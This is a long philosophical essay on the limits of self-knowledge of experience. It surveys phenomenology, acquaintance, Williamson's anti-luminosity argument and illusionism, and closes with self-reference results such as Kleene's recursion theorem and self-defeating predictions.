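Husserl's method began with the phenomenological reduction. A person who performs it stops relying on her ordinary beliefs about the world so that she can study how the world appears to her. Thomasson (2003), in *Introspection and phenomenological method*, compares this to putting a sentence in quotation marks. A quoted command is still a command, but the reader studies it instead of obeying it. Similarly, someone who performs the reduction while looking at a tree still believes the tree is there but does not rely on that belief. Husserl wanted people to treat all their beliefs about the natural world this way at once.

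Merleau-Ponty thought that nobody could finish the job, and that this was the most important lesson the reduction had to teach. His argument in the preface to *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) can be put like this:

1. Reflection is itself an episode in the life of the person who reflects, and it takes time.
2. It relies on a body, a language and habits of perception that she had before she began.
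3. A complete reflection would have to take in that episode and everything it relies on.
4. No single episode can do this.
5. So no reflection is complete.

He concluded that people should still reflect, knowing that they depend on a life they were living before they reflected on it.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which has the same weakness as Ryle's regress, because one reflection may examine what another relied on. But the second premise adds a new possibility, that every reflection relies on the *same* things, such as having a body and a point of view, which would then always stay in the background.

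But a person can study something while relying on it. Linguists write grammars of English in English. They depend on its rules even in the sentences that state them, and the grammars can still be correct. Merleau-Ponty gives a good reason to think that nobody will ever finish describing experience. A defender of Shapiro's thesis would need some feature of experience that must remain unknown, and Merleau-Ponty does not identify one.

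### Awareness without a second look

Everyone discussed so far, except Husserl and Heidegger, has assumed that a person must have an experience and then do something further to it in order to know it. If every experience comes with pre-reflective self-awareness, she does not depend entirely on the second step.

Jean-Paul Sartre argued in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that an experience must already involve some awareness of itself. If a person became aware of an experience only through a second act, she would need a third act to become aware of the second, and so on. Either the series never ends, or it ends with an act of which she is not aware, and it is hard to see how that act could make her aware of anything. Sartre's example is a man counting the cigarettes in his case. The man is thinking about the cigarettes and not about himself, but if somebody asks him what he is doing, he answers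 immediately that he is counting.

The quick answer is suggestive, but he might be able to give it because he remembers what he set out to do. Sartre himself didn't think this kind of awareness amounted to knowledge. He pointed out that children who can add correctly often can't explain how they did it.

The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi has developed the idea in *Self-Awareness and Alterity* (1999) and later work. He argues that a person could not recognise the pain she reflects on as her own unless she had already been aware of it in some way. He agrees with Natorp that reflection changes experience, but thinks it can do so by bringing out features that were already there, as a listener can pick out the cello part in a quartet. This would explain how reflection can both change an experience and reveal something about it, though it does not show how often reflection succeeds.

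Strawson, in *Self-awareness*, tries to prove that every experience involves an awareness of its subject, even in a newborn baby or a sea snail, if sea snails have experience. Simplified, the proof is:

1. When a subject has an experience, having that experience is a property of the subject.
2. To have such a property is to experience having it.
3. To experience a property that a thing has at that moment is to experience the thing.
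4. So in every experience the subject experiences itself.

He expects critics of the second step to object that dancers do not dance their dancing. He replies that experiencing simply *is* experiencing one's experiencing, and that this is as certain as any tautology. The reply protects the step from refutation but leaves it with very little content, because if the sea snail meets the standard, meeting it cannot require much knowledge.

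Howell would object to the third step. A person can perceive the sun's rising by watching the sky brighten before the sun appears, and she can hear a cat she hasn't found. Strawson could reply that these are not intrinsic properties of the sun or the cat, whereas an experience is an intrinsic property of its subject. But on Howell's view, even an intrinsic property reveals its owner only if it appears as part of that owner, and experiences don't. Strawson goes further and identifies the subject with its experience. On that view, anyone who is aware of a pain is already aware of herself, so the self is not elusive.

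In the earlier paper, Strawson argues that if all awareness involves awareness of itself, that self-awareness cannot come a moment later, because the last moment of any stretch of awareness would then lack it. He also believes that people can be aware of themselves in the present *attentively*, which is much more controversial. When he attends to a headache, his experience usually includes a sense of attending to something, but he finds that he can let this sense lapse so that only the pain remains, in full attention. He describes the same exercise with the blue of the sky. He also finds that after focusing on the bare fact of being conscious and then letting go, he can be aware of himself simply as a mental presence. He compares the difficulty to keeping one's balance on a wire, and suggests that Ryle might have discovered all this if he had tried a little meditation.

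Strawson admits that nobody can check this publicly and that an opponent could always explain it as very quick glances backward. This is a serious problem, because a series of quick glances might feel exactly like continuous self-awareness. If he is right, however, a mind can attend to itself in the present, and the arguments of Comte and Ryle fail in their strict form. Even then, the person with the headache knows what it is like while she attends to it in this unusual way, but she still has to rely on memory or retention for what it was like before. And in the purest case, where awareness has almost no content besides itself, there is hardly anything to learn.

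Traditional images don't settle whether an experience can be aware of itself. Opponents of the idea point to a knife, which cannot cut itself, and an eye, which cannot see itself without a mirror. Defenders of self-acquaintance prefer the flame of a candle, which lights up the room and needs no second candle to be seen. Williford, in *Self-acquaintance, intrinsic properties, and physicalism*, sees nothing incoherent in the idea that consciousness appears to itself. He thinks that whenever a conscious episode is aware of something, it is also aware of itself, although the colours and sounds within it are not aware of anything. Some philosophers, including Zahavi, deny that this self-awareness is a relation. Williford thinks that it may be one, but that it must come from the internal structure of the episode, because the episode cannot lose its self-awareness the way a wall can lose its paint.

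He also thinks introspection reveals little. A person whose awareness does not seem to her to have parts can easily conclude that it seems to have *no* parts. In the stage illusion of the headless woman, the audience doesn't see a head and takes this for seeing that there isn't one. Someone who examines a patch of red and finds nothing in it but red may be making the same mistake. Williford suspects that the sensation has a complicated physical structure too fine for her to make out. Perhaps it does, but then she is ignorant of the sensation's hidden nature, not of what it is like for her.

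### Giving up the inner observer

Thomasson argues that people can learn about their experience without any self-observation, by starting from what they are aware of in the world. Suppose Bob says, "Bonnie is on the train." A listener who doubts him can still conclude that Bob *stated* that Bonnie is on the train, and then talk about his statement. She doesn't need to observe anything further, because anyone who understands the word "state" can take this step. Similarly, a person who sees a red apple can move from "There is a red apple" to "It appears to me that there is a red apple", and then to "I have an appearance of a red apple". The last sentence is about her experience, but she reached it by looking only at the apple.

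This avoids Comte's problem, since nothing has to observe itself, and she does not have to interrupt her seeing to find out that she sees. It also explains her advantage over other people. A man who is going deaf can lie that the television sounds loud and clear, and others may believe him, because only he has the experience from which to take the first step.

But the method sometimes reveals very little about an experience. Someone who thinks the stock market will rise can say, "It appears to me that the stock market will rise", even though a coming rise doesn't look or sound like anything. When she moves from describing the world to describing how it appears to her, she has not yet said whether the appearance is sensory, or what its sensory character is. Thomasson leaves open how people know this. Her method is a good way to find out what one believes, doubts or intends, and how the world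 seems, but a person who wants to know whether she has missed something in the taste of the coffee will need a different method.

Clark (2005), in *Killing the Observer*, thinks that a person who tries to observe her own experience has misunderstood her situation. According to Clark, people consist of their experience rather than observing it as they observe the world. A person can walk around a blue chair to see it from other angles, but she cannot walk around the blue to get a better view of it. Clark thinks people believe they observe their experience because the brain has to model the organism as a self facing a world. For many people, this self feels like a point behind the eyes, separate from everything in front of it. They then suppose that their experience is in front of it too.

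Clark explains the feeling that this blue has a quality nobody can put into words by starting from the hypothesis that experience is information about the world. The brain represents colours along several dimensions but does not represent how it does this, which is why blue seems simple and impossible to analyse. A person can say how one blue compares with others. If she adds, "But my blue is like *this*", she gives no further information, even to herself. Clark concludes that there is no private fact here for her to know, and if so, there is also none for her to be ignorant of.

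People who believe in private facts will object that she does learn something from "this", and that Clark has assumed that only the kind of information he can explain counts as knowledge. Who is right depends on whether having an experience is already a way of knowing it.

Even if Clark is right, some ignorance remains. A person may be unable to tell whether the blue she saw a minute ago was lighter than the one she sees now, and Clark accepts that how two shades compare is a question of fact. The limit he describes also need not apply to every mind. He says that people have no direct awareness of how their brains code colour because they never needed it to guide their behaviour. A creature that did need it might have that awareness, and could then tell itself much more about blue than people can.

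## Arguments about whether having an experience is knowing it

Many philosophers who think having an experience is a way of knowing it begin with acquaintance, which Bertrand Russell made well known in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A person is acquainted with something if she is aware of it directly, without inferring it from anything else. Russell's test was whether she could doubt that the thing exists. Someone looking at a table can doubt there is a table, because something else might be causing her to see one, but she can't doubt the brown she seems to see. So she is acquainted with the brown and only indirectly aware of the table. Russell thought that a person who sees a shade of colour knows it "perfectly and completely". She can still learn truths about it, such as that it is darker than some other shade, but she could not know the colour itself any better.

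Russell claimed completeness only for knowledge of things, but most of what people might not know about their experience consists of truths. His claim therefore settles less than it seems to about whether people can fully know their experience.

### Acquaintance after Russell

Duncan's *Experience is Knowledge* starts from a puzzle about what experience contributes to knowledge. When a visitor to the zoo sees a tiger, information travels from the tiger to her eyes and brain, she has a visual experience, and she comes to believe that there is a tiger in front of her. But it seems that her brain could have produced the belief without the experience, and that she would still have known about the tiger. Duncan answers that the experience was already knowledge. By seeing the tiger, she knew *of* it, in Russell's sense of knowing a thing, whether or not she went on to believe anything. He adds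 that a person can know of a pain in her knee just by feeling it.

On this view, nobody could have an experience and know nothing of it. But suppose the visitor clearly sees all forty-seven stripes on the side of the tiger facing her. She still can't say how many she saw. (Philosophers usually make this point with a speckled hen.) She knows the tiger's striped look as a thing, but doesn't know a simple truth about it. Shapiro could therefore accept everything Duncan says and reply that his own claim is about truths. The example gives his claim little support, though, because she could find out the number by counting while she looks.

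Gertler (2012), in *Renewed Acquaintance*, defends acquaintance as a source of truths, but claims less for it than Russell did. She asks her readers to pinch themselves gently and attend to the feeling. A reader can then use the feeling itself to think about what she is feeling. Gertler believes that some judgments people form in this way have three features:

- The experience that makes the judgment true is tied to it directly, and does not merely cause it.
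- The person's justification depends only on her conscious states at that moment.
- The judgment is more strongly justified than any empirical judgment that lacks the first two features.

A true belief can fall short of knowledge even if it was caused by the fact that makes it true. An evil genius who controlled a man's thoughts could make him believe that an evil genius controlled his thoughts, and this belief would be true without being knowledge. Gertler thinks a judgment about a pain can be knowledge because the pain is part of the judgment's content. Philosophers who model introspection on perception think instead that a pain causes the judgment that one is in pain, much as a table causes the judgment that there is a table.

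Gertler claims only that *some* introspective judgments are like this, and she allows that they may be rare. She takes no position on whether acquaintance is complete. So even if she is right, someone could know very securely that they feel *this* pinching sensation and still not know a good deal else about it.

### How much an experience reveals

Shapiro's claim conflicts more directly with revelation, the thesis that having an experience discloses its nature to the person who has it. But the thesis comes in several strengths. Roelofs, in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, separates six claims that philosophers often run together. In slightly simplified form, they are:

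| | Nothing is hidden | Nothing is false |
|---|---|---|
| Having the experience | If she has it, it seems to her on introspection that she has it. | If it seems to her that she has it, she has it. |
| Understanding it | If she has it, she can form a concept of it from the experience itself. | She can form such a concept only if she has it. |
| Its nature | Reflecting on that concept can reveal its whole nature. | Whatever reflection presents as part of its nature really is part of it. |

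A person could accept everything in the right-hand column and still agree with Shapiro. Whatever seemed to her to be true of her experience would be true, but there would be more to the experience than she was aware of. Defenders of self-knowledge often argue for the right-hand column and then write as if they had established the left. For example, Strawson's remark that to seem to feel pain is to be in pain rules out imaginary pains, but not a real pain with features that the sufferer has missed.

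The claim at the bottom left is the hardest to believe. Roelofs cites the philosopher Philip Goff, who says that the taste of mint and the look of red have nothing in common. Goff can be sure of this only if reflection would reveal any likeness between them. If it wouldn't, the two experiences might be alike in a way that nobody can notice. This would be a fact about what the experiences are like, and not only about their causes, so it is the kind of fact that a defender of Shapiro needs. But it is hard to see how anyone could establish that such a likeness exists. One might also doubt that a likeness nobody can notice is a likeness in how two experiences feel.

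David Lewis, who rejected revelation, argued that if people knew exactly what the qualities of their experiences were, those qualities could have no hidden structure. That is a serious problem for panpsychists, who believe that all fundamental physical things are conscious. On one version of their view, a headache consists of a vast number of tiny experiences that nobody with a headache has ever noticed. Roelofs defends a version of revelation that is strong enough to count against physicalism but weak enough to allow for these unnoticed experiences. If they exist, they belong to the headache's hidden nature, and a person who doesn't know about them may still know perfectly well how her head feels.

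The bottom-left claim is also only that reflection *can* reveal the whole nature of an experience. Someone who accepts all six claims can therefore agree that most people know little about their experience most of the time, because they are in a hurry or thinking about something else. She has to deny only that some of this ignorance would remain no matter how much they reflected.

### What Mary learns

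In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, though he later changed his mind.

If Jackson's description is right, seeing red was *necessary*, or nearly so, for Mary to know what it is like. (David Hume thought that a person who had seen every shade of blue but one might be able to imagine the missing shade.) Whether it was also *sufficient* matters more here. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, points out that the story assumes Mary notices her new experience. Someone can be in a room with a cat and learn nothing about it because she is not aware of it. Likewise, if Mary were too busy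 looking for her keys to pay attention to the red door she was walking through, she might learn nothing about red. Duncan would presumably answer that she knew the red as a thing as soon as she saw it. But she could not yet use that knowledge to tell anyone, or herself, what she had been missing.

Suppose she does notice. She looks at a rose for a minute and thinks, "So that's what red is like." The next day, as with Roden's two reds, she can't say which of two slightly different roses matches the first. Perhaps she knew the exact shade while she was looking at it and forgot it overnight, as Russell would say. Or perhaps she only ever took in something less specific. Mary's story is compatible with both accounts, since she learns something on either one. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that she learns anything, because he thought someone who really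 knew every physical fact about colour vision would already know what to expect.

Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that Mary gains abilities to recognise, remember and imagine red, but learns no new fact. Abilities come in degrees, so knowing what red is like would too. Mary knows it well enough to pick out a tomato, and with practice she might know it as well as a painter does. On this account it makes little sense to ask for complete knowledge of red, but at any stage she lacks practice, not a fact that is permanently out of reach.

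### Feeling cold without knowing it

Timothy Williamson gave the best-known argument against complete self-knowledge in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He calls a condition luminous if, whenever a person is in it, she is in a position to know that she is. Williamson argues that hardly any conditions are luminous, and that even feeling cold, which seems to be a clear example, is not.

In the version that Srinivasan sets out in *Are We Luminous?* (2013), a woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing. She warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so that if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Divide the morning into milliseconds, from time 0 at dawn to time *n* at noon. If dawn is at six, *n* is 21,600,000. Let *C(i)* mean that she feels cold at time *i*, and *K(i)* that she knows at time *i* that she feels cold. The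 argument has two main premises:

1. If *C(i)*, then *K(i)*. (If she feels cold, she knows it.)
2. If *K(i)*, then *C(i + 1)*. (If she knows that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.)

At dawn she feels cold, so *C(0)* is true. By the first premise she knows it, so *K(0)* is true. By the second premise she still feels cold a millisecond later, so *C(1)* is true. Then the first premise gives *K(1)*, the second gives *C(2)*, and so on. After 21,600,000 rounds we reach *C(n)*, which means she feels cold at noon. But she feels hot at noon, so one of the premises must be false. Williamson thinks it is the first.

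Williamson's case for the second relies on the idea that knowledge has to be *safe*, meaning roughly that the person could not easily have been wrong. In Srinivasan's example, someone looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, but what she sees is a film of rain on a screen that a prankster has put up outside. If the rain had just stopped, she would still have believed it was raining, so she doesn't know that it is.

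At the last millisecond at which the woman feels cold, she believes that she feels cold, and she is right. A millisecond later she no longer feels cold, but the difference is so slight that she could easily still believe that she does. Her true belief was therefore not safe, and so it was not knowledge. Srinivasan supports this by assuming that people tend to form the same belief in nearly identical cases. For example, someone who thinks that a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. Even if the woman stops believing that she feels cold at exactly the right millisecond, she gets it right partly by luck.

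The argument differs from the ancient puzzle in which taking away one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, although both use a vague word and the puzzle depends on that vagueness. The argument's second premise requires that a person still feel cold a millisecond later only if she *knows* that she feels cold now. Srinivasan adds that the argument would still work if "cold" had a sharp boundary. Suppose that feeling cold meant having at least 100 units of some feeling. When the woman had exactly 100, she would feel cold, but her belief that she did would be unsafe.

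### When feeling and judging are linked

Williamson's argument assumes that the woman could have the same sensations and judge them differently, which Brian Weatherson and Selim Berker both question. Weatherson suggests that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold could be the same state of the brain. Berker suggests that whether someone feels cold may depend partly on how she judges. In either case the feeling and the belief are *constitutively* linked, meaning that one is part of what the other is, so they can't vary independently as rain and a belief about rain can. As long as the woman considers the question as carefully as possible, she will believe that she feels cold exactly when she really does. There is no nearby situation in which she wrongly believes it, so her belief is safe. *Luminosity Regained* (Berker 2008) objects that Williamson needs feeling and belief to be radically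 mismatched even under ideal reflection, which no serious defender of luminosity would grant.

Srinivasan replies that a safe belief isn't enough for knowledge, because confidence comes in degrees. Her example is Henrietta, who watches full glasses drain. Henrietta believes that a glass is at least half empty exactly when it is, and for her, believing something means being at least 80 per cent confident of it. When the glass is 49 per cent empty, she is already 79 per cent confident that it is at least half empty. She never has a false belief about the glass, but she comes so close to having one that Srinivasan doubts whether she knows that it is at least half empty when it reaches 50 per cent. Similarly, the woman's confidence that she feels cold falls gradually. Even if she stops believing it at exactly the right moment, she comes close to having a false belief just afterwards, because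 she is still almost as confident as she was just before.

Berker thinks this standard is far too high. He imagines someone whose confidence that she feels cold rises and falls exactly with how cold she feels, and asks how anyone could be more reliable than that. Srinivasan answers with the example of Henry, who is 20 per cent confident that a glass is at least half full when it is plainly only a fifth full. Henry's confidence also rises and falls with the water level, yet he is bad at judging whether the glass is at least half full.

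This is a good answer to Berker's example, but it doesn't show that near misses destroy knowledge. Srinivasan's best case for that claim is Mirra, who is 70 per cent confident that a row of real barns is a row of barns, and 69 per cent confident of the same about a row of fakes behind it. Most people would probably hesitate to say that Mirra knows the first row are barns, but perhaps only because 70 per cent seems too low for knowledge.

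Srinivasan also admits that a defender of luminosity could say that feeling cold is simply judging, after reflection, that one feels cold. There would then be no separate feeling for the judgment to track, and examples about glasses and barns would be irrelevant. But a person who knows that she feels cold would not have found anything out, and her knowledge would be unlike other knowledge. It would also be unlike acquaintance, which Russell thought was awareness of something that is there regardless of what a person judges.

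Vanrie (2020), in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*, holds that no one, including Srinivasan, has yet produced a successful version of the argument. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, allows that it may work against the claim that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it, but denies that it carries over straightforwardly to beliefs. Another paper, *Anti-luminosity*, finds that Williamson's argument about feeling cold fails, but still rejects perfect self-knowledge, offering a simple refutation of the claim that people always know *whether* they feel cold.

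### From borderline cases to exact descriptions

If Williamson is right, the woman's ignorance may still seem very slight. For most of the time she feels cold, she knows that she does, and she fails to know it only near the boundary. Even there, she might know exactly how she feels and be unsure only whether to call it "cold". Srinivasan notes that a person can hear that French and German sound different without being able to say which is which.

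But the same reasoning applies to more exact descriptions, and every feeling is near the boundary of some of these. Suppose that feelings of cold could be measured in units, and that the woman cannot reliably distinguish feelings less than *d* units apart. If she knows that her feeling is between *a* and *b*, then every feeling within *d* of hers must also be between *a* and *b*, because otherwise she could easily have been wrong. So *b* − *a* must be at least 2*d*. If *d* is 3, she may be able to know that her feeling is between 30 and 40, but she cannot know at any moment of the morning that it is between 34 and 36.

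This is more useful to Shapiro than the borderline cases. With practice the woman might make *d* smaller, as wine tasters presumably do for taste, but it would reach zero only if her confidence jumped at exactly the right places. Srinivasan describes a version of Henrietta whose confidence jumps from 0 to 80 per cent at the moment the glass becomes half empty. Berker himself observes that physical systems rarely behave like that. So people would remain slightly ignorant of exactly how they feel, however hard they tried. But this ignorance is not structural, because a creature whose confidence did jump would not have it, and Srinivasan presents her conclusion as one about "creatures like us".

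The conclusion still depends on there being a fact about the woman's feeling that is more precise than any judgment she can make. A philosopher who thinks that feeling and judging are constitutively linked may deny this, and say that the feeling is between 30 and 40 but that there is no further fact about where in that range it falls.

### Ignorance of how the brain does it

Shapiro's claim is easy to confuse with a thesis that the philosopher Colin McGinn defended in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never reach that property. Monkeys, for instance, will presumably never have the concept of an electron. He argued that human beings are in the same position with regard to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness:

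1. Introspection makes people aware of their experience, but not of how it depends on the brain.
2. Observing a brain reveals things in space, and the theories that explain those things never need to mention consciousness.
3. People have no other way to form a concept of the property that connects the two.
4. So they will never understand it.

The second step is open to doubt, since scientists often introduce concepts for things they can't observe. But the first step matters more here. McGinn assumes that introspection gives people access to their own experience. In his view, they can't grasp the link between that experience and the brain. A person might know everything about what her headache is like and have no idea how a brain could produce it.

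McGinn's later writing makes the same assumption. In *Phenomenological Ignorance*, he asks why people can't know what it is like to be a very different creature. He starts from their knowledge of their own experience, and finds that they can extend it to creatures with similar experience but not to those with radically different experience. He calls this a relative limitation, because one creature may know what another can't. In *Strange Ignorance*, he imagines intelligent people whose brains somehow prevent them from telling whether dogs and cats are both animals, or whether mountains are convex or concave. He suspects that human brains similarly prevent people from grasping the philosophical nature of ordinary things. If he is right, the limit is permanent for human beings, but it isn't specific to experience or to the person who has it.

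### Questions nobody can ask

Perhaps what people don't know about their experience is something they can't even ask about. When people don't know something, they can usually at least state the question. *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (Oxford University Press, 2017) gives the example of whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even. Everyone understands the question, though nobody will ever know the answer.

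In *Inexpressible Ignorance* (2015), the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta describes a kind of ignorance that he thinks a person can't express. Suppose space exists independently of the things in it. Then everything in the universe could have been a metre to one side of where it is, and nothing would have looked different. A person seems not to know which of these positions she is in. But if she asks, "Where in space am I?", she already has an answer, "I'm here", which would have been true wherever she was. Dasgupta thinks this answer still leaves her ignorant of something.

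Some thoughts about experience are similar, such as Clark's example, "My blue is like *this*." If blue had always looked to a person the way yellow does, she would have thought the same thing in the same words and been right, so the words don't distinguish the two possibilities. But exchanging blue and yellow would have changed what it is like for her to look at the sky, whereas moving the whole universe, as in Dasgupta's example, would have changed nothing that she is aware of. If acquaintance with an experience gives her any knowledge of it, she is not wholly ignorant of which of the two she has, even though her words may not specify it.

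The clock example fits Dasgupta's model even less well. The writer can ask, "What did the second stroke sound like to me?" She understands the question but may have no way to answer it, so her case is more like that of the dinosaurs. A hidden likeness between mint and red would fit the model better. She can ask whether some such likeness exists, but if one does, she lacks the concept she would need to ask about that particular likeness.

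Even this might not make experience special. The second part of the same essay, republished on the APA's blog (2017), questions the assumption that inexpressible facts must be rare and connected with something like consciousness, art or paradox. If any exist, there might be a great many, all around us. People would then be unable to express everything about their experience for the same reason they couldn't express everything about a squirrel.

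### If there is no phenomenal character

Illusionists, who think that phenomenal character only seems to exist, need not think that experience as a whole is an illusion. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) says that someone can be right that she is seeing a red postbox but wrong that her experience has a reddish feel. He borrows the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's example of a solid object that looks like a Penrose triangle, a drawing of a triangle that could not exist. A viewer who takes the object for an impossible triangle sees a real thing but badly misrepresents it. Frankish thinks that people may misrepresent their own brain states in a similar way.

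If illusionism is true, experiences have no phenomenal character for people to be ignorant of. There was nothing the clock strokes were like for the writer, so she can't have missed part of it. She is wrong to think there was, and she doesn't know what happened in her brain, but scientists can study that from outside, and nothing suggests that it must stay hidden. Oddly, then, illusionists and the strongest believers in revelation agree that no experience has a phenomenal character unknown to the person having it.

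Frankish discusses an illusionist argument from the philosopher Amber Ross, who thinks that a real property can't depend on what anyone believes about it. If phenomenal character were real, people should therefore be able to attend carefully to an experience they are having and get its character wrong. But it is very hard to describe a plausible case of this, so Ross concludes that phenomenal character is more like the content of a fiction. By her standard, anyone who defends luminosity by saying that the woman's judgment partly determines whether she feels cold is already an illusionist. I suspect most realists would say this goes too far, because prices depend on what buyers and sellers believe and are still real.

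Dennett's version uses pictures whose colours change repeatedly without the viewer noticing. Dennett asks whether the viewer's experience changed before she noticed. If she says yes, her experience may be changing all the time without her knowing. If she says no, her experience seems to be no more than what she judges it to be. If she says she doesn't know, it is unclear what could settle the matter.

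Shapiro would presumably say yes, and he could argue that noticing a change requires comparing how something looks now with how it looked before. The viewer might have been fully aware of brown at one moment and of green at the next without comparing them. She would then be ignorant of a fact about her experience over time without being wrong about any moment of it.

Shabasson argues for illusionism from the gap between having an experience and knowing it. He thinks that realists have only four options, and that none of them makes sense:

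1. *There is experience, and awareness of it that can be wrong.* Imagine a chamber that puts its occupant in agony for ten minutes while making her aware of the agony as intense pleasure. On another setting it does the reverse. Shabasson bets that everyone would choose the first setting. If so, only the awareness matters to what it is like for her, and the experience does no work.
2. *There is only awareness.* But then there is nothing for it to be awareness of.
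3. *There is only experience.* Imagine an anaesthetic that lets a patient's pain occur but blocks all her awareness of it. She would have no reason to prefer one that stopped the pain, so a pain without awareness isn't like anything.
4. *There is experience, and awareness of it that cannot be wrong.* Then part of what makes something an experience is that its subject knows it to be one. Any definition of "experience" would go in a circle, like defining a cow as whatever Prince Charles knows to be a cow.

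The fourth objection is the weakest. Shabasson says that if the rest of an experience were enough without the knowledge, a person could have the experience and not know it. That doesn't follow, because the rest might guarantee the knowledge even if the knowledge isn't part of the definition of an experience. Similarly, three equal sides guarantee three equal angles in a flat triangle, but the triangle can be defined without mentioning its angles.

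A realist can also resist the chamber thought experiment. If being "aware of agony as pleasure" means that the occupant *feels* pleasure, then her experience is pleasant and there is no agony for her to be wrong about. If it means only that she judges that she is enjoying it, a sensible person might well refuse to go in. Strawson's general reply to illusionists is similar: an illusion of pain would already hurt. Illusionists answer that pain "seems" present only in the sense that a person judges and reacts as if it were, which realists find incredible.

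Shapiro believes that people know their experience in part, so he would choose an option that Shabasson doesn't list, which is that awareness could be correct but incomplete. A person may know that her head aches, for example, without noticing that the ache comes in waves. Shabasson could respond with a smaller version of his anaesthetic example: if she is unaware of the waves, they are no part of what the headache is like for her. Shapiro would then have to say that she *is* aware of the waves but doesn't yet know about them. Shabasson's argument doesn't allow for this, because he treats being aware of an experience and knowing what it is like as the same state. Philosophers who believe in pre-reflective self-awareness distinguish the two, and Sartre denied that such awareness amounts to knowledge.

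## What can be proved about any system that describes itself

Logicians, physicists and computer scientists have proved theorems about self-description that hold for any system that meets their assumptions, whether it is a brain, a computer or a set of three switches. Several limit what a system can find out about itself. If one of them applied to experience, it would prove that every mind is permanently ignorant of something about its own experience, which introspection and thought experiments have not yet established.

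### A program that has its own code

It can seem obvious that nothing could contain a complete description of itself. A letter that quoted itself in full would have to include the quotation, and the quotation inside that one, and so on without end. Complete self-knowledge would then be impossible for a very simple reason. But consider this text:

> Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

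Anyone who follows the instruction reproduces the whole text word for word. The sentence appears once as an instruction to follow and once as a string to copy, so the string does not need to contain another copy of the sentence.

Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine. In 1938, the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, the recursion theorem, which states that a program can obtain its own complete code and then do anything computable with it, such as measuring its length or simulating part of it. The theorem assumes a system that can run any program and treat programs as data, with no limit on time or memory.

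To prove it, let *g* be any computable task that takes a program's code and an ordinary input *y*. We want a program *e* that performs *g* on its own code, so that running *e* on *y* gives *g(e, y)*.

1. If *p* is a program with two inputs, let *s(p, x)* be the code of the program we get by fixing the first input of *p* at *x*. A computer can write this code mechanically.
2. Write a program *m* that takes inputs *x* and *y* and computes *g(s(x, x), y)*.
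3. Let *e* be *s(m, m)*.

Running *e* on *y* is the same as running *m* on *m* and *y*, which gives *g(s(m, m), y)*. Since *s(m, m)* is *e*, the result is *g(e, y)*.

Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses the theorem to prove that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete description of itself. He adds that the system may be unable to obtain such a description, because no general method can infer a system's rules from its behaviour. In Kleene's construction, the programmer supplies the description rather than the program discovering it.

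John von Neumann had reached a similar design in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. His design had two parts, a working machine and a tape that describes it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, build on both ideas. They construct an "introspection program" that simulates its own code inside a virtual machine, and argue that an AI system may need something like it to keep improving itself without outside help. They find only "quasi-introspection" in current language models, partly because the models have incomplete access to their own workings. They rightly present this as a judgment about how engineers build the models and not as a consequence of Kleene's theorem, since the theorem establishes only that some programs have their own code. How accurately language models report their own states is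 a separate, experimental question.

Kleene's theorem refutes the argument that self-knowledge must be incomplete because nothing can contain a complete account of itself. It gives much less support to the claim that people can know their experience completely. People don't have their own code, and a woman who had a full description of her brain would be in the position of Jackson's Mary, who knew everything physical about seeing red before she had seen it. Code also specifies what a system would do in any situation, but not which situation it is in. The writer at her desk wants to know how the second stroke of the clock sounded to her, and she can't learn that from a general description of her hearing.

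### Predictions that defeat themselves

Having a complete description of a system doesn't guarantee being able to predict it. Suppose somebody claims to have a program *P* that can predict any program that prints either "yes" or "no". Given the program's code, *P* always finishes and always correctly states which word it will print. We can build a program *D* that works like this:

1. *D* obtains its own code, by Kleene's method.
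2. *D* runs *P* on that code.
3. If the prediction is "yes", *D* prints "no". If the prediction is "no", *D* prints "yes".

Whatever *P* predicts about *D* is false, so *P* cannot exist. The proof needs the assumption that *P* always finishes, because a predictor that ran forever when given *D* would avoid mistakes by never making a prediction.

An outside observer can easily predict *D* by running *P* and reversing the answer. A program that always prints "yes" can also easily predict itself. The argument therefore rules out a single method that predicts every program, including programs built to run the method and do the opposite of what it predicts. It doesn't show that any particular program is unpredictable. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the limit to every non-trivial question about what programs do. No program can answer such a question correctly for all programs from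 their code alone.

The argument is about what *D* will do next, whereas Shapiro's claim is about what a person is experiencing now. To apply it to present experience, we would have to suppose that judging an experience to be a certain way always makes it some other way. Svozil makes the same kind of assumption about physical measurements, supposing that measuring a quantity always disturbs it, turning the outcome *o* into a different outcome *δ(o)*. He proves that there is then a self-measurement the system cannot carry out.

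Brentano's anger, which lessens when a person sets out to observe it, may seem to be a case of this, but a predictable disturbance is not much of an obstacle because the observer can correct for it. Someone who knows that a cold thermometer lowers the temperature of her tea by half a degree can add half a degree to the reading. Svozil also notes that in classical physics observers could in principle make the disturbance as small as they liked, as when a very light pendulum is coupled to a very heavy one. He thinks quantum mechanics prevents this, because the observer and the object must exchange at least one quantum of action. A disturbance that small seems unlikely to prevent people from knowing how angry they are.

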